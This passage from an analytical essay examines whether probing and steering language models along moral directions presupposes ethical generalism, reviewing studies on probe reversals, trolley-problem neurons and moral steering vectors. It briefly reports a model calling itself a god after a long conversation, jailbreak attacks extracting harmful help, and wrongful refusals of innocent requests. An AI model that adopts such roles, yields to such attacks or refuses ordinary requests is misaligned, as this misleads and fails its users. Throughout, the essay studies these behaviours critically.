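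To rule this out for factuality, they fitted a new probe to a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day questions, so that it had to find something that stayed the same in both. Then they replayed two longer conversations. In one, which comes from an earlier publication, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe kept working for general questions about science, but on questions about the topic of the conversation its margin became negative in both cases. Gemma's accuracy on its answers followed a similar pattern:

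| Questions | Before any conversation | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's consciousness | 86% | 36% | not tested |
| Chakras | 78% | not tested | 0% |

The chakras conversation is the more telling one, since people can reasonably disagree about the right answers to some questions about consciousness.

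The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma showed similar but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version hardly changed. The researchers could not run the longer conversations on Qwen, because it answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with.

They suspect that the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. When they replayed a debate in which two models argued about whether they were conscious, the readings swung back and forth with each speaker. Science-fiction stories on related themes had much less effect, perhaps because a story is openly fiction. When they extended the chakras conversation with a final exchange in which the model criticised its earlier replies, the readings moved part of the way back.

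Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels and looks for a direction that gives consistent signals for yes and no answers, did no better. The researchers ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that were at least 90% accurate on general questions outside any conversation. After a long conversation, many of those runs did worse than chance even on general questions.

The study covered only a few conversations, and because the probes read the hidden state after the model had answered, it is hard to say whether what they measured affects the model's behavior. (In a separate test, steering also had opposite effects before and after one of the conversations.) A larger gap for the ethical question is that the improved probe was only for factuality. Nobody has shown whether an ethics probe fitted to both ordinary and opposite-day questions would still work after a conversation that, for example,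 gradually made excuses for cruelty.

### A changed reason or a changed reading

Even a confirmed reversal of an ethics direction would not be an example of holism. Holists think that the facts of a case can change how a consideration counts. A joke that is welcome in a pub is unwelcome at a graveside, because the people there are in a different situation. Announcing opposite day changes only the relation between a verdict and the number that represents it. Cruelty is still just as wrong, and no holist would say otherwise.

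The two kinds of change can look identical in an experiment. Earlier, *g* stood for how much a feature contributes to the verdict in a given context. Let *m* stand for how the verdict shows up along the direction, with *m* = 1 when the direction works as intended and *m* = −1 when it is reversed. The effect that a researcher measures is

*m* × *g* × *x*

so a change of sign in either *m* or *g* changes the sign of the result. Suppose that deception lowers a model's approval reading by 4 in ordinary stories and raises it by 4 in stories about a card game. That could be a real change of polarity, since bluffing makes the game more fun, or it could be that something about the stories has reversed the direction.

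To tell these apart, the researcher needs some comparison whose verdict nobody disputes, such as helping an injured player versus kicking one. The numbers here are invented:

| Explanation | Effect of deception, ordinary story | Effect of deception, card game | Helping minus kicking, ordinary story | Helping minus kicking, card game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception changes polarity | −4 | +4 | +10 | +10 |
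| The direction reverses | −4 | +4 | +10 | −10 |

The Gemma results show that this check is harder than it looks. Readings reversed on questions about the topic of conversation but not on general questions, so a researcher who checked only general questions would have thought the direction was working. The comparison has to be close enough to the disputed case to share any local reversal, but the closer it is, the more likely a particularist is to dispute the verdict on it too. Injuries at a card table are probably a reasonable compromise, though I doubt there is a general method for choosing a comparison.

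These reversals undermine the first premise of the charge of generalism, that the same vector measures wrongness in every text. This doesn't support particularism, because particularists had no reason to reject that premise. Someone who relies on a verdict direction assumes that it keeps measuring wrongness from one text to the next, which may be false but is an assumption about a measuring instrument rather than a theory of ethics.

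### Whether the framing selects the features

A milder possibility is that context affects which features are active. Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, looked for this effect using 54 moral prompts. They used Transluce, a platform that lists the neurons most notably active for a prompt, with an AI-written description of what each responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained a word such as "moral" or "harm" from a fixed list, and removed 88 neurons that matched for irrelevant reasons.

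The most useful prompts were 31 versions of the trolley problem, in which you can save five people from a runaway trolley by diverting it so that it kills one person instead. Fifteen versions changed how you divert it, for example with a lever, a software command or a military order. The other sixteen kept the lever and changed who the people were. Some of the most active features matched the setting. When the people were sports fans, the largest group of neurons concerned sports, and a neuron for the word "override" ranked near the top in the software version. But the features did not always match the setting so closely, and the software version had only one small group of neurons about programming.

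Dasdan and colleagues hypothesize that the wording of a prompt may determine a frame, such as medicine or railways, within which the model then computes its answer. Their data also fit simpler explanations. A neuron that responds to the word "lever" will be active when a prompt contains "lever", whether or not the neuron affects the verdict. In their main comparison, between the versions that changed the method and those that changed the people, they detected no difference in how highly the first ethics-related neuron ranked (*p* = 0.35).

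About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-related in every group of prompts, but they ranked higher for the trolley problems. The highest-ranked ethics-related neuron was typically third for those problems and ninth for the other prompts. Much of this difference depends on one neuron whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and saving people. If that neuron isn't counted as ethics-related, the highest-ranked one for the trolley problems is typically sixth or seventh.

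The model's recommendations also varied. It favoured diverting the trolley in 19 of the 31 versions, opposed it in one and gave no clear recommendation in 11. It opposed diverting when that would save five wealthy people and kill one homeless person, but recommended it when the groups were swapped. The researchers kept only one response to each prompt, so chance could explain the difference. They also studied only one model and had no comparable prompts about non-moral matters. The neuron data came from separate runs that produced different responses, and the researchers did not intervene on any neurons, so the study can't show that the active features influenced any recommendation.

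If someone did show that framing selects features, the ethical meaning would depend on what the model was responding to. Dasdan and colleagues use "vocabulary trap" for the possibility that incidental wording changes a verdict while everything morally relevant stays the same. Holists and atomists would both call that a mistake, since neither thinks that choosing "trolley" over "tram" can change whether a reason counts for or against an act. A medical frame might instead lead the model to detect that a patient had not consented, which both sides may consider relevant. The finding would therefore be evidence about holism only if the framing changed the facts of the case, and a researcher would still need the four-case test to see how those facts affected the verdict.

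### Why researchers keep to straight lines

Even if features can be curved, layered or reversed, one reason to keep looking for straight directions is that more flexible methods can find almost anything.

This is a particular danger for methods that try to show which algorithm a network uses. In causal abstraction, a researcher proposes an algorithm, looks for the part of the hidden state that corresponds to one of its steps, and copies that part from one input's hidden state into another's. If the output changes as the algorithm predicts, that is evidence that the network uses the algorithm. The researcher also needs an alignment map, a function, usually linear, that translates hidden states into the algorithm's terms.

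Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the method shows nothing without some such limit. Under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can perfectly match any network that performs a task to any algorithm for that task. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden states and that, for each possible output, some hidden state at each layer would produce it. The map can then work like a codebook, with a separate entry for every hidden state, chosen to fit the algorithm.

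Their experiments suggest that this problem arises in practice. In one task, a sentence introduces Juana and Kristi, then says that Kristi gave something to someone, and the model has to supply "Juana". Using a flexible non-linear map, the researchers matched a simple algorithm for this task to untrained language models with random weights, and the match was perfect on held-out examples. They also matched it to small trained models that could not do the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect match only for the fully trained model that had learned the task.

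In the example of the promise not to keep your next promise, the atomist's formula, 5*a* − 6*ab*, and the holist's, (5 − 6*b*)*a*, give the same verdicts. The earlier suggestion was to look inside a model to see which formula it uses. But by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, a researcher with unrestricted maps could find either one in the same network. The internal evidence can favour one side only if the researcher limits in advance what counts as finding a formula.

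Restricting the search to linear directions is one such limit. Someone can adopt it because a good fit is more informative when the model is less flexible, which is also why a scientist tries a straight line before a curve with twenty adjustable parameters. A particularist could follow this rule of method as readily as anyone else.

A particularist might still worry that the rule favours the other side. If researchers look only for separate, straight directions for harm, deception and so on, they can find nothing else, and the results will tend to resemble a list of moral factors. Csordás and colleagues make a similar complaint about the whole field, which they say is converging on methods that can detect only linear solutions. The worry is reasonable, and it means that the lack of reports of curved or layered moral features is only weak evidence that models don't have them. But a linear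 search of a model that treated every case as an indivisible whole would mostly find nothing, so it would not produce false evidence of atomism.

*Parasite Features* (2026) found that even some linear maps pick out false pathways. They link features that have no causal connection in the model but that together imitate the variable the researcher had in mind. In one test, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Maps that could only rotate the hidden state sometimes failed to recover anything meaningful, while more flexible linear maps were more likely to recover something spurious.

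Researchers argued for years about the same trade-off in probes. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed remedies, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise, and say that none settled the matter. The practical response is to add checks suited to each claim. If a linear map seems to show that consent controls how much deception affects a model's verdict, the researcher can fit the same kind of map to something that shouldn't matter, such as whether the deceived person's name begins with a vowel. If the vowel seems to have the same control, the original result is no evidence about consent.

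## What changes when a direction is imposed

A probe doesn't change the model, so a researcher can ignore a wrong score for an unusual case. A steering vector that is wrong for such a case changes what the model writes. Steering therefore seems to commit its user to more than probing does. Someone who applies a vector against deception to every text seems to have accepted that deception always counts against an act, but whether they have depends partly on where in the network they add the vector.

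### A constant push at the end of the network

Suppose that a researcher adds α*d* to the hidden state just before a linear output. The new score is

*w* · (*h* + α*d*) + *b* = (*w* · *h* + *b*) + α(*w* · *d*)

The last term doesn't contain *h*, so it adds the same amount to every text's score. With weights of (1, 3, 0.5), a direction of (0, 1, 2) and α = 0.5, every score rises by 0.5 × (3 + 1) = 2.

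Language models divide the hidden state by its overall size before the last multiplication, so the same vector has less effect when the hidden state is large. But dividing by a positive number can't change the sign of a score. If a positive score means the model ranks "wrong" above "permissible", the higher-ranked word still depends only on whether *w* · *h* + α(*w* · *d*) is above zero. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, accordingly treats this final step as approximately linear.

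A constant push shifts the threshold for calling an act wrong, but it doesn't give any consideration the fixed weight that atomism requires. Suppose that acts scoring above 0 count as wrong, and that three acts score −5, −1 and 3. Adding 2 gives −3, 1 and 5, which has the same effect as lowering the threshold to −2. Only the middle act gets a new verdict, and the order of the three stays the same. If deception counted in favour of one of these acts before the push, it still does.

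### The same push earlier on

When the researcher adds the vector at an earlier layer, it passes through the later non-linear steps, so its effect can depend on the text, as the small pleasure network illustrates. The network's inputs record whether someone takes pleasure in an event (*x*₁) and whether the event is another's suffering (*x*₂), and its score is *h*₁ − *h*₂. The table compares adding 0.5 to the pleasure input with adding 0.5 to the first hidden unit (*h*₁), just before the output.

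| Case | Original score | Change when *x*₁ rises by 0.5 | Change when *h*₁ rises by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless event, nobody enjoys it | 0 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Harmless event, someone enjoys it | +1 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Suffering, nobody enjoys it | 0 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Suffering, someone enjoys it | −1 | 0 | +0.5 |

The late push adds 0.5 to the score in all four cases. The early push raises the score in the first case and lowers it in the third. In the other two, it raises both hidden units equally, and these increases cancel, so the score stays the same.

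In the earlier notation, a small early push along a contributory direction changes the verdict by about *g*(context) × α, where *g* is the model's own gate for that consideration. Adding a fixed pleasure vector to this network's inputs only makes it respond as if more pleasure were present. The network still treats pleasure in suffering as bad.

Steering often works only near the output. Billa found that in one small model, vectors for factual answers, such as the country a city belongs to, had no effect at the middle layer and worked only at late layers. In another small model, however, a vector for refusing requests worked at the middle layer. So a vector that works well may be one whose push is close to constant.

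### Changing the facts or pushing the answer

Even an early vector may push the model towards a particular answer rather than act like extra pleasure or extra deception. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) tested for this difference in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*

They first trained models to write down the state of a puzzle after each move changed it. They then edited the hidden state to represent a different puzzle state from the one written down. As expected of a vector that changes the facts, the main model applied the next move to the edited state 80% and 91% of the time in two versions of the puzzle, and changing the next move changed the result accordingly.

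Shih and colleagues got a different result with a common kind of steering vector, which they made by averaging internal signals from prompts that demonstrated a task, such as translating English into Spanish. They added the vector to prompts whose examples were scrambled. In the two models they tested, the vectors achieved 54% and 82% of the effect of copying in the correct hidden states at all the remaining layers. But these vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference between a scrambled prompt and a correct one, and when scaled down to that difference they did almost nothing. When the researchers changed which labels stood for which answers, the unsteered models followed the new labels, but the effect of steering did not reverse. The main comparison covers only one task per model, chosen because steering worked well on it.

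A similar test for ethics would add a deception vector to the model's activations as it reads a story about fraud and one about bluffing at poker. If the vector makes the model treat the act as more deceptive, the wrongness score should rise for the fraud and hardly at all for the bluff. If it just pushes the model towards answering "wrong", both scores should rise. The studies of moral steering described next did not include this test.

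### How researchers steer moral judgments

The simplest approach uses one fixed vector per moral concern. Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, built five such vectors for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one for each concern in Moral Foundations Theory. Each vector is the average hidden state for virtuous sentences minus the average for matching sentences about vice. In one pair, both sentences start with "At the animal shelter," but one describes volunteering compassionately and the other describes ignoring the animals.

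At the strongest setting, the care vector raised the share of virtuous completions from 65% to 92%, as judged by GPT-5. Hu and colleagues describe the share as above 85% across the five concerns, but their detailed figures are 76% for fairness and 61% for loyalty. The loyalty share was higher, at 69%, when the vector was applied at half that strength.

Hu and colleagues also wanted the model to refuse harmful requests without refusing innocent ones that sound dangerous, such as "Where can I euthanize my sick dog?" Fixed vectors helped only a little. They think one reason is that moral concerns conflict. A son who kills the scammer who robbed his mother may be showing loyalty as well as doing harm, so a vector that always promotes loyalty could lead the model to excuse the killing.

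Their solution, Adaptive Moral Fusion, first runs a probe that divides a total probability of 1 among ten categories, a virtue and a vice for each concern. It then gives each concern's vector the weight

max(0, probability of the vice − 0.2) × base strength

and adds up the results. If the probe gives the son's revenge a 60% probability of being a violation of care and 5% of being disloyal, the care vector gets 0.4 times the base strength and the loyalty vector gets nothing. With this method, attacks designed to extract harmful help succeeded 19.66% of the time, and the model wrongly refused 2.00% of innocent requests. Lower thresholds caused more wrongful refusals, and higher ones let more attacks through. The comparison of thresholds used the same two tests as the headline results, which may flatter them a little.

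The weights in this formula vary with context but never become negative, so the method can give loyalty no weight in a case but can't steer against it. This resembles Guarini's weak contributory standard, with the addition of disablers. Oddly, if an act violated all five concerns equally, no vice could get a probability above 0.2, and the method would not steer at all.

Liga and Yu (2025), in *Which Neurons Nudge Normative Stance?*, built a new vector for every pair of prompts, such as "Lying to save lives is morally" and "Lying to save face is morally". They subtracted one prompt's internal activity at its last word from the other's, then added the result at the same position in ten layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Before the main test, they tried a small addition in each layer and flipped the vector's sign if the answer moved the wrong way. At the best strength, 57 of the 284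 pairs (20.1%) shifted in the expected direction by more than a threshold set on neutral prompts. Because this method checks the sign for each pair, it assumes very little about whether a direction keeps the same polarity across cases. But the user has to know beforehand which way the answer should go, and a vector made for one pair isn't meant for use on another.

In *Where Paths Split*, Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026) steered three models between utilitarian reasoning and deontology, which judges acts by duties and rules. They looked for layers where both kinds of reasoning used the same attention heads but then led to different units, and blocked the path to the units for the unwanted framework. The steering worked in both directions in two models, but in the third, Vicuna, blocking the deontological path lowered the utilitarian share from 80.86% to 61.02%.

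In a second step, Yuan and colleagues found a pair of directions at each of these layers and adjusted the size of the push to each text. Suppose that one text reads 2 on the line between the frameworks, another reads −1, and the target is 0.5. A fixed push of −1.5 would take them to 0.5 and −2.5. Their method instead pushes the first by −1.5 and the second by +1.5, so that both reach 0.5. It uses context only to remove context's effect on this reading. With this method, the models usually came close to the requested mixture of frameworks, and Vicuna went almost all the way to utilitarianism when asked. However, the main score depends on whether the model is more likely to continue "From a" with the start of "utilitarianism" or of "deontology", which is weak evidence about its reasons.

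Outside ethics, researchers have made steering depend on the input in other ways. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) keeps the direction fixed but computes its strength as a weighted sum of the entries of the current hidden state plus a constant. Since that sum can be negative, the method can add the vector in one context and subtract it in another. *IDEEA* (2026) picks from several directions, and in *Learning to Steer* (2025) a small network predicts a new vector for each input.

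| Method | Direction | Can the push reverse from one text to another? |
|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, fixed vectors | The same for every text | No |
| Hu and colleagues, Adaptive Moral Fusion | A mixture that depends on the text | No, but each part can drop to zero |
| Yuan and colleagues, second step | The same line for every text | Yes |
| Liga and Yu | New for each pair of prompts | Yes |
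| *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* | The same for every text | Yes |

Steering does not have to treat every case alike. People may use a fixed vector only because it is simple and takes little compute.

### When the vector pushes the wrong way

A vector that works on average can have the opposite of its intended effect on particular texts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, called such inputs "anti-steerable". They tested two models on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about personality and attitudes. In many of the sets that were hard to steer, almost half of the questions were anti-steerable. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, found that about a third of questions were anti-steerable across 36 such sets,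 with the share in each set ranging from 3% to 50%. Steering made the desired answer to these questions less likely, but it did not necessarily change the model's choice.

The explanation seems to be that a difference of means is an average. Suppose showing the desired trait moves the hidden state by +1 along some line in 70 texts and by −1 in the other 30. The average difference is +0.4. Adding it moves all 100 texts by 0.4 in the same direction, which is the wrong direction for the 30. Braun and colleagues found that steering worked better when the individual differences pointed in similar directions and the two sets of hidden states were well separated. In *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026) confirmed across a wider range of settings that separation goes with successful steering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors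 in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that one straight direction is often too simple to capture the behaviour.

Tan and colleagues found that part of the variation depended on whether the desired answer was labelled A or B, even though they had balanced the labels when building the vectors. So a holist cannot treat all 30 backward texts as cases in which a consideration changed polarity. The results also come from older models and mostly non-moral questions, so the one-third figure may not apply to moral steering in a current model.

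### A rule of thumb that cannot be set aside

A fixed vector works much like a principle used as a guide. It influences the model's behavior across cases but is not a claim about why any act is right. A company might add a vector against deception to its customer service chatbot while accepting that bluffing at poker and hiding plans for a surprise party are fine. It needs to believe only that the vector does more good than harm across the requests the chatbot will receive. Utilitarians and particularists can both accept rules of thumb on those terms.

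Particularists can reply, with good reason, that guides mislead in exactly the unusual cases. A vector built from averages suits the typical case, so it will tend to err when a case differs from the typical one in some way that matters. Imagine the same chatbot answering messages for a women's shelter, when a violent man asks whether his wife is staying there. To use invented numbers, suppose steering makes 98 out of 100 replies better by 1 unit each and the other two worse by 10 each. The net gain is 78, so the vector is worth having. If those two replies are each worse by 60, there is a net loss of 22. A user who reports only that steering helped in 98% of cases has therefore not answered the objection, because that figure leaves out how much worse the other replies were.

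A vector is also a worse guide than a rule of thumb in that it goes into every text, whatever the circumstances. A receptionist who normally tells callers the truth would notice that this caller is different and drop the rule. Later layers might reduce the vector's effect, as in the pleasure network, or an engineer might add a detector that switches it off, as Hu and colleagues did. But someone has to fit the detector on familiar cases too, so the particularist can repeat the objection. In one small example, the act that violates all five concerns equally gets no steering at all.

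I think this is a serious objection to relying on fixed vectors where the stakes are high, but it doesn't show that their users are generalists. Generalists and particularists could agree about the shelter and turn the vector off. Steering does commit its user to more than probing does, because the user has to think the benefits of steering outweigh its mistakes. Generalists and particularists can both make that judgment, since it depends on which cases are likely and how much harm the mistakes would do.

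### The choice of contrast pairs

Users take on a less visible commitment when they choose the examples used to build the vector. *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) shows how far a vector's effect can differ from what its name suggests. Xu and Sun built a Kantian vector by taking hidden states under an instruction to reason as a Kantian and subtracting those under a neutral instruction. They built a utilitarian vector the same way. A language model then scored the steered answers from 0 to 1 for both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning.

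Written instructions separated the frameworks well, raising one score and lowering the other. The vectors did not. Whichever one the researchers added in the main experiment, the average scores differed by at most a few hundredths of a point, and at the higher strength between a twentieth and a third of the paired answers were identical word for word. The two contrasts can be written as

Kantian − neutral = *s* + *d*

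utilitarian − neutral = *s* − *d*

where *s* is what the two have in common and *d* is what separates them. In all three models, *d* made up only 5 to 8% of each vector's squared length. The common part resembled the effect of asking for *some* ethical framework without naming one. Pushing along *d* alone, at larger strengths, recovered between a quarter and four tenths of the effect of written instructions.

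Choosing a better contrast therefore helps, but it also changes which property the vector represents. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) derives its vector for utilitarianism by contrasting stable with unstable reasoning, and stability is yet another property. Someone who tries to impose a moral principle as a standard may instead impose something that no moral theory mentions.

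The labels on the pairs are moral judgments too. Hu and colleagues took their key words from published dictionaries of moral terms and had a language model write the sentences, with no large-scale check by people. The English dictionary lists "obey" as a virtue of authority, and the Chinese one lists "demonstration", meaning a protest, as a vice. One of the Chinese sentences for this vice describes launching a protest against a leader's new policy. A vector built from many such pairs would push a model away from protest in general, including protest against an unjust policy. The user may never have considered whether disobedience always counts against an act, but using the vector assumes that it does.

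The balance of examples also affects the vector. Suppose, to simplify, that going from the worse version of a scene to the better one shifts the hidden state by *v*, and that including a joke shifts it by *j*. In a pub, the better version has the joke, so the difference is *v* + *j*. At a graveside, the better version leaves it out, so the difference is *v* − *j*. With equal numbers of both, the average is *v*, and the vector neither encourages nor discourages jokes. With 80 pub scenes and 20 graveside scenes, the average is *v* + 0.6*j*, and the vector encourages jokes even at funerals.

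Particularists can build a vector this way without giving up their view, because they can judge each pair separately without a rule connecting the judgments. But averaging the pairs treats them as examples of a single property, and it gives a fixed sign to any feature that appears mostly on one side. A user who thinks that jokes, pleasure or disobedience can make an act better or worse has to include pairs of both kinds. Adding more scenes won't help if they all share one setting, such as a pub.
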